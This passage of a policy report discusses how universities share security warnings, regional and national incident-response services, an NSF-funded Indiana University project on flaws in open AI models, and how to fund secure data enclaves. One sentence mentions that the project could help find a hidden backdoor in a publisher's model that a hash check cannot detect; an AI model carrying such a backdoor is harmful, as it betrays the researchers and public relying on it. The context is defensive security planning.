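Computing centres also warned one another poorly during the 2020 intrusions. The supercomputing centre in Jülich told the German branch of Cray, ARCHER's supplier, which told Cray's British branch, which told ARCHER's operators. The UK's regional centres kept information to themselves, and universities without links to them knew even less than Bath did. Bath's email system also filed messages about the incident as spam.

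Shared services can pass on warnings faster and monitor systems overnight. If 50 universities split the cost of one post staffed around the clock, each would pay less than a tenth of one salary.

The Regional Security Operations Center (RSOC) at the University of Texas at Austin serves the state's universities and government. In *A hidden hand in the research lab* (2026), RSOC offers them reviews of their REDCap servers, technical signs of known attacks and advice during an incident. It also advises universities to look for REDCap servers that research groups set up without telling central IT. A local service is well placed to help find these servers because its staff can get to know the institutions.

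Jisc, the nonprofit that runs the UK's academic network, has an incident response team for universities. Bath notified the team on 12 May 2020, the day after it first heard of the attacks, and the team coordinated with the National Cyber Security Centre. But six days later the team asked Bath for a long list of details, most of which Bath had already sent. A university can prepare by agreeing on one contact person and one place to store the evidence.

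Trusted CI, a programme that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) has long supported, helps research projects plan their security through guidance and training. It would suit a centre that is designing an enclave, but it doesn't monitor projects' networks, so a centre that suspects an intrusion needs an operations centre instead.

Indiana University will receive $1.18 million from the NSF to study weaknesses in open AI models that scientists use, according to *Университет Индианы займётся поиском уязвимостей в открытых ИИ-моделях* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The researchers will identify the most popular models, map their flaws, and build tools that help scientists judge the risks, find safer alternatives and produce fixes. They will test the tools on Jetstream2, an NSF cloud service for research. OmniSOC, a security operations centre for higher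 education based at the university, is also taking part.

The project could help the university group deal with any hidden backdoor in the publisher's own version of a model, which a hash check can't detect. NSF made the award only in September 2026, so the group can't base its plans on the tools yet.

The staff who run these services won't know which files on a cluster are dangerous unless the group tells them. The services are also mainly for universities, which leaves out the evaluator and the biology institute. CASC mentions that some institutions subscribe to another institution's protected environment, and a nonprofit could ask a nearby university for the same arrangement.

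### Who should pay

Universities divide the cost differently. At Washington University in St. Louis, the centre or department that runs a facility for NIH data pays to build it and keep it compliant, including for an outside review every three years, according to the university's *NIST SP 800-171 Compliance for Controlled-Access Data Security*. Miami asks researchers to include the cost of the enclave in their grant budgets.

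Charging the department or the grant for compliance gives researchers a reason to limit how much restricted data they hold, but also a reason to decide that their data isn't restricted. A set of expert answers about viruses may also stay dangerous for years after the grant ends. For this reason, CASC warns against using one-time grants to pay for compliance.

A university can also pay for its enclave through indirect costs, the share of a grant that covers overheads such as buildings and networks. But EDUCAUSE Review's *Understanding Proposed Changes to Federal Grantmaking Requirements* (2026) describes a proposed federal rule under which, all else being equal, agencies would prefer applicants with lower indirect cost rates. A university that paid for its enclave this way could then lose grants to one without an enclave. Congress has blocked the rule, but the block will lapse on 11 December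 2026 unless Congress extends it.

The case for public money is that most of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the university. Mitch and colleagues found the same problem in the chemical and nuclear industries, where companies had too little reason to prevent disasters that would mainly harm others. A department that spends $200,000 on an enclave protects the public far more than itself, so it may reasonably prefer to spend the money on a postdoc.

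Funders that require protection, or that pay for hazardous data, should therefore cover the fixed cost of a few shared enclaves. Projects could pay for the computing they use, so they still have a reason to keep their work there small. If an enclave costs $600,000 a year to run, three projects sharing it would each have to pay $200,000, but 30 would each pay only $20,000. A break-in could then expose all 30 projects, so each should have its own storage and encryption keys, even though this makes sharing a little more expensive.
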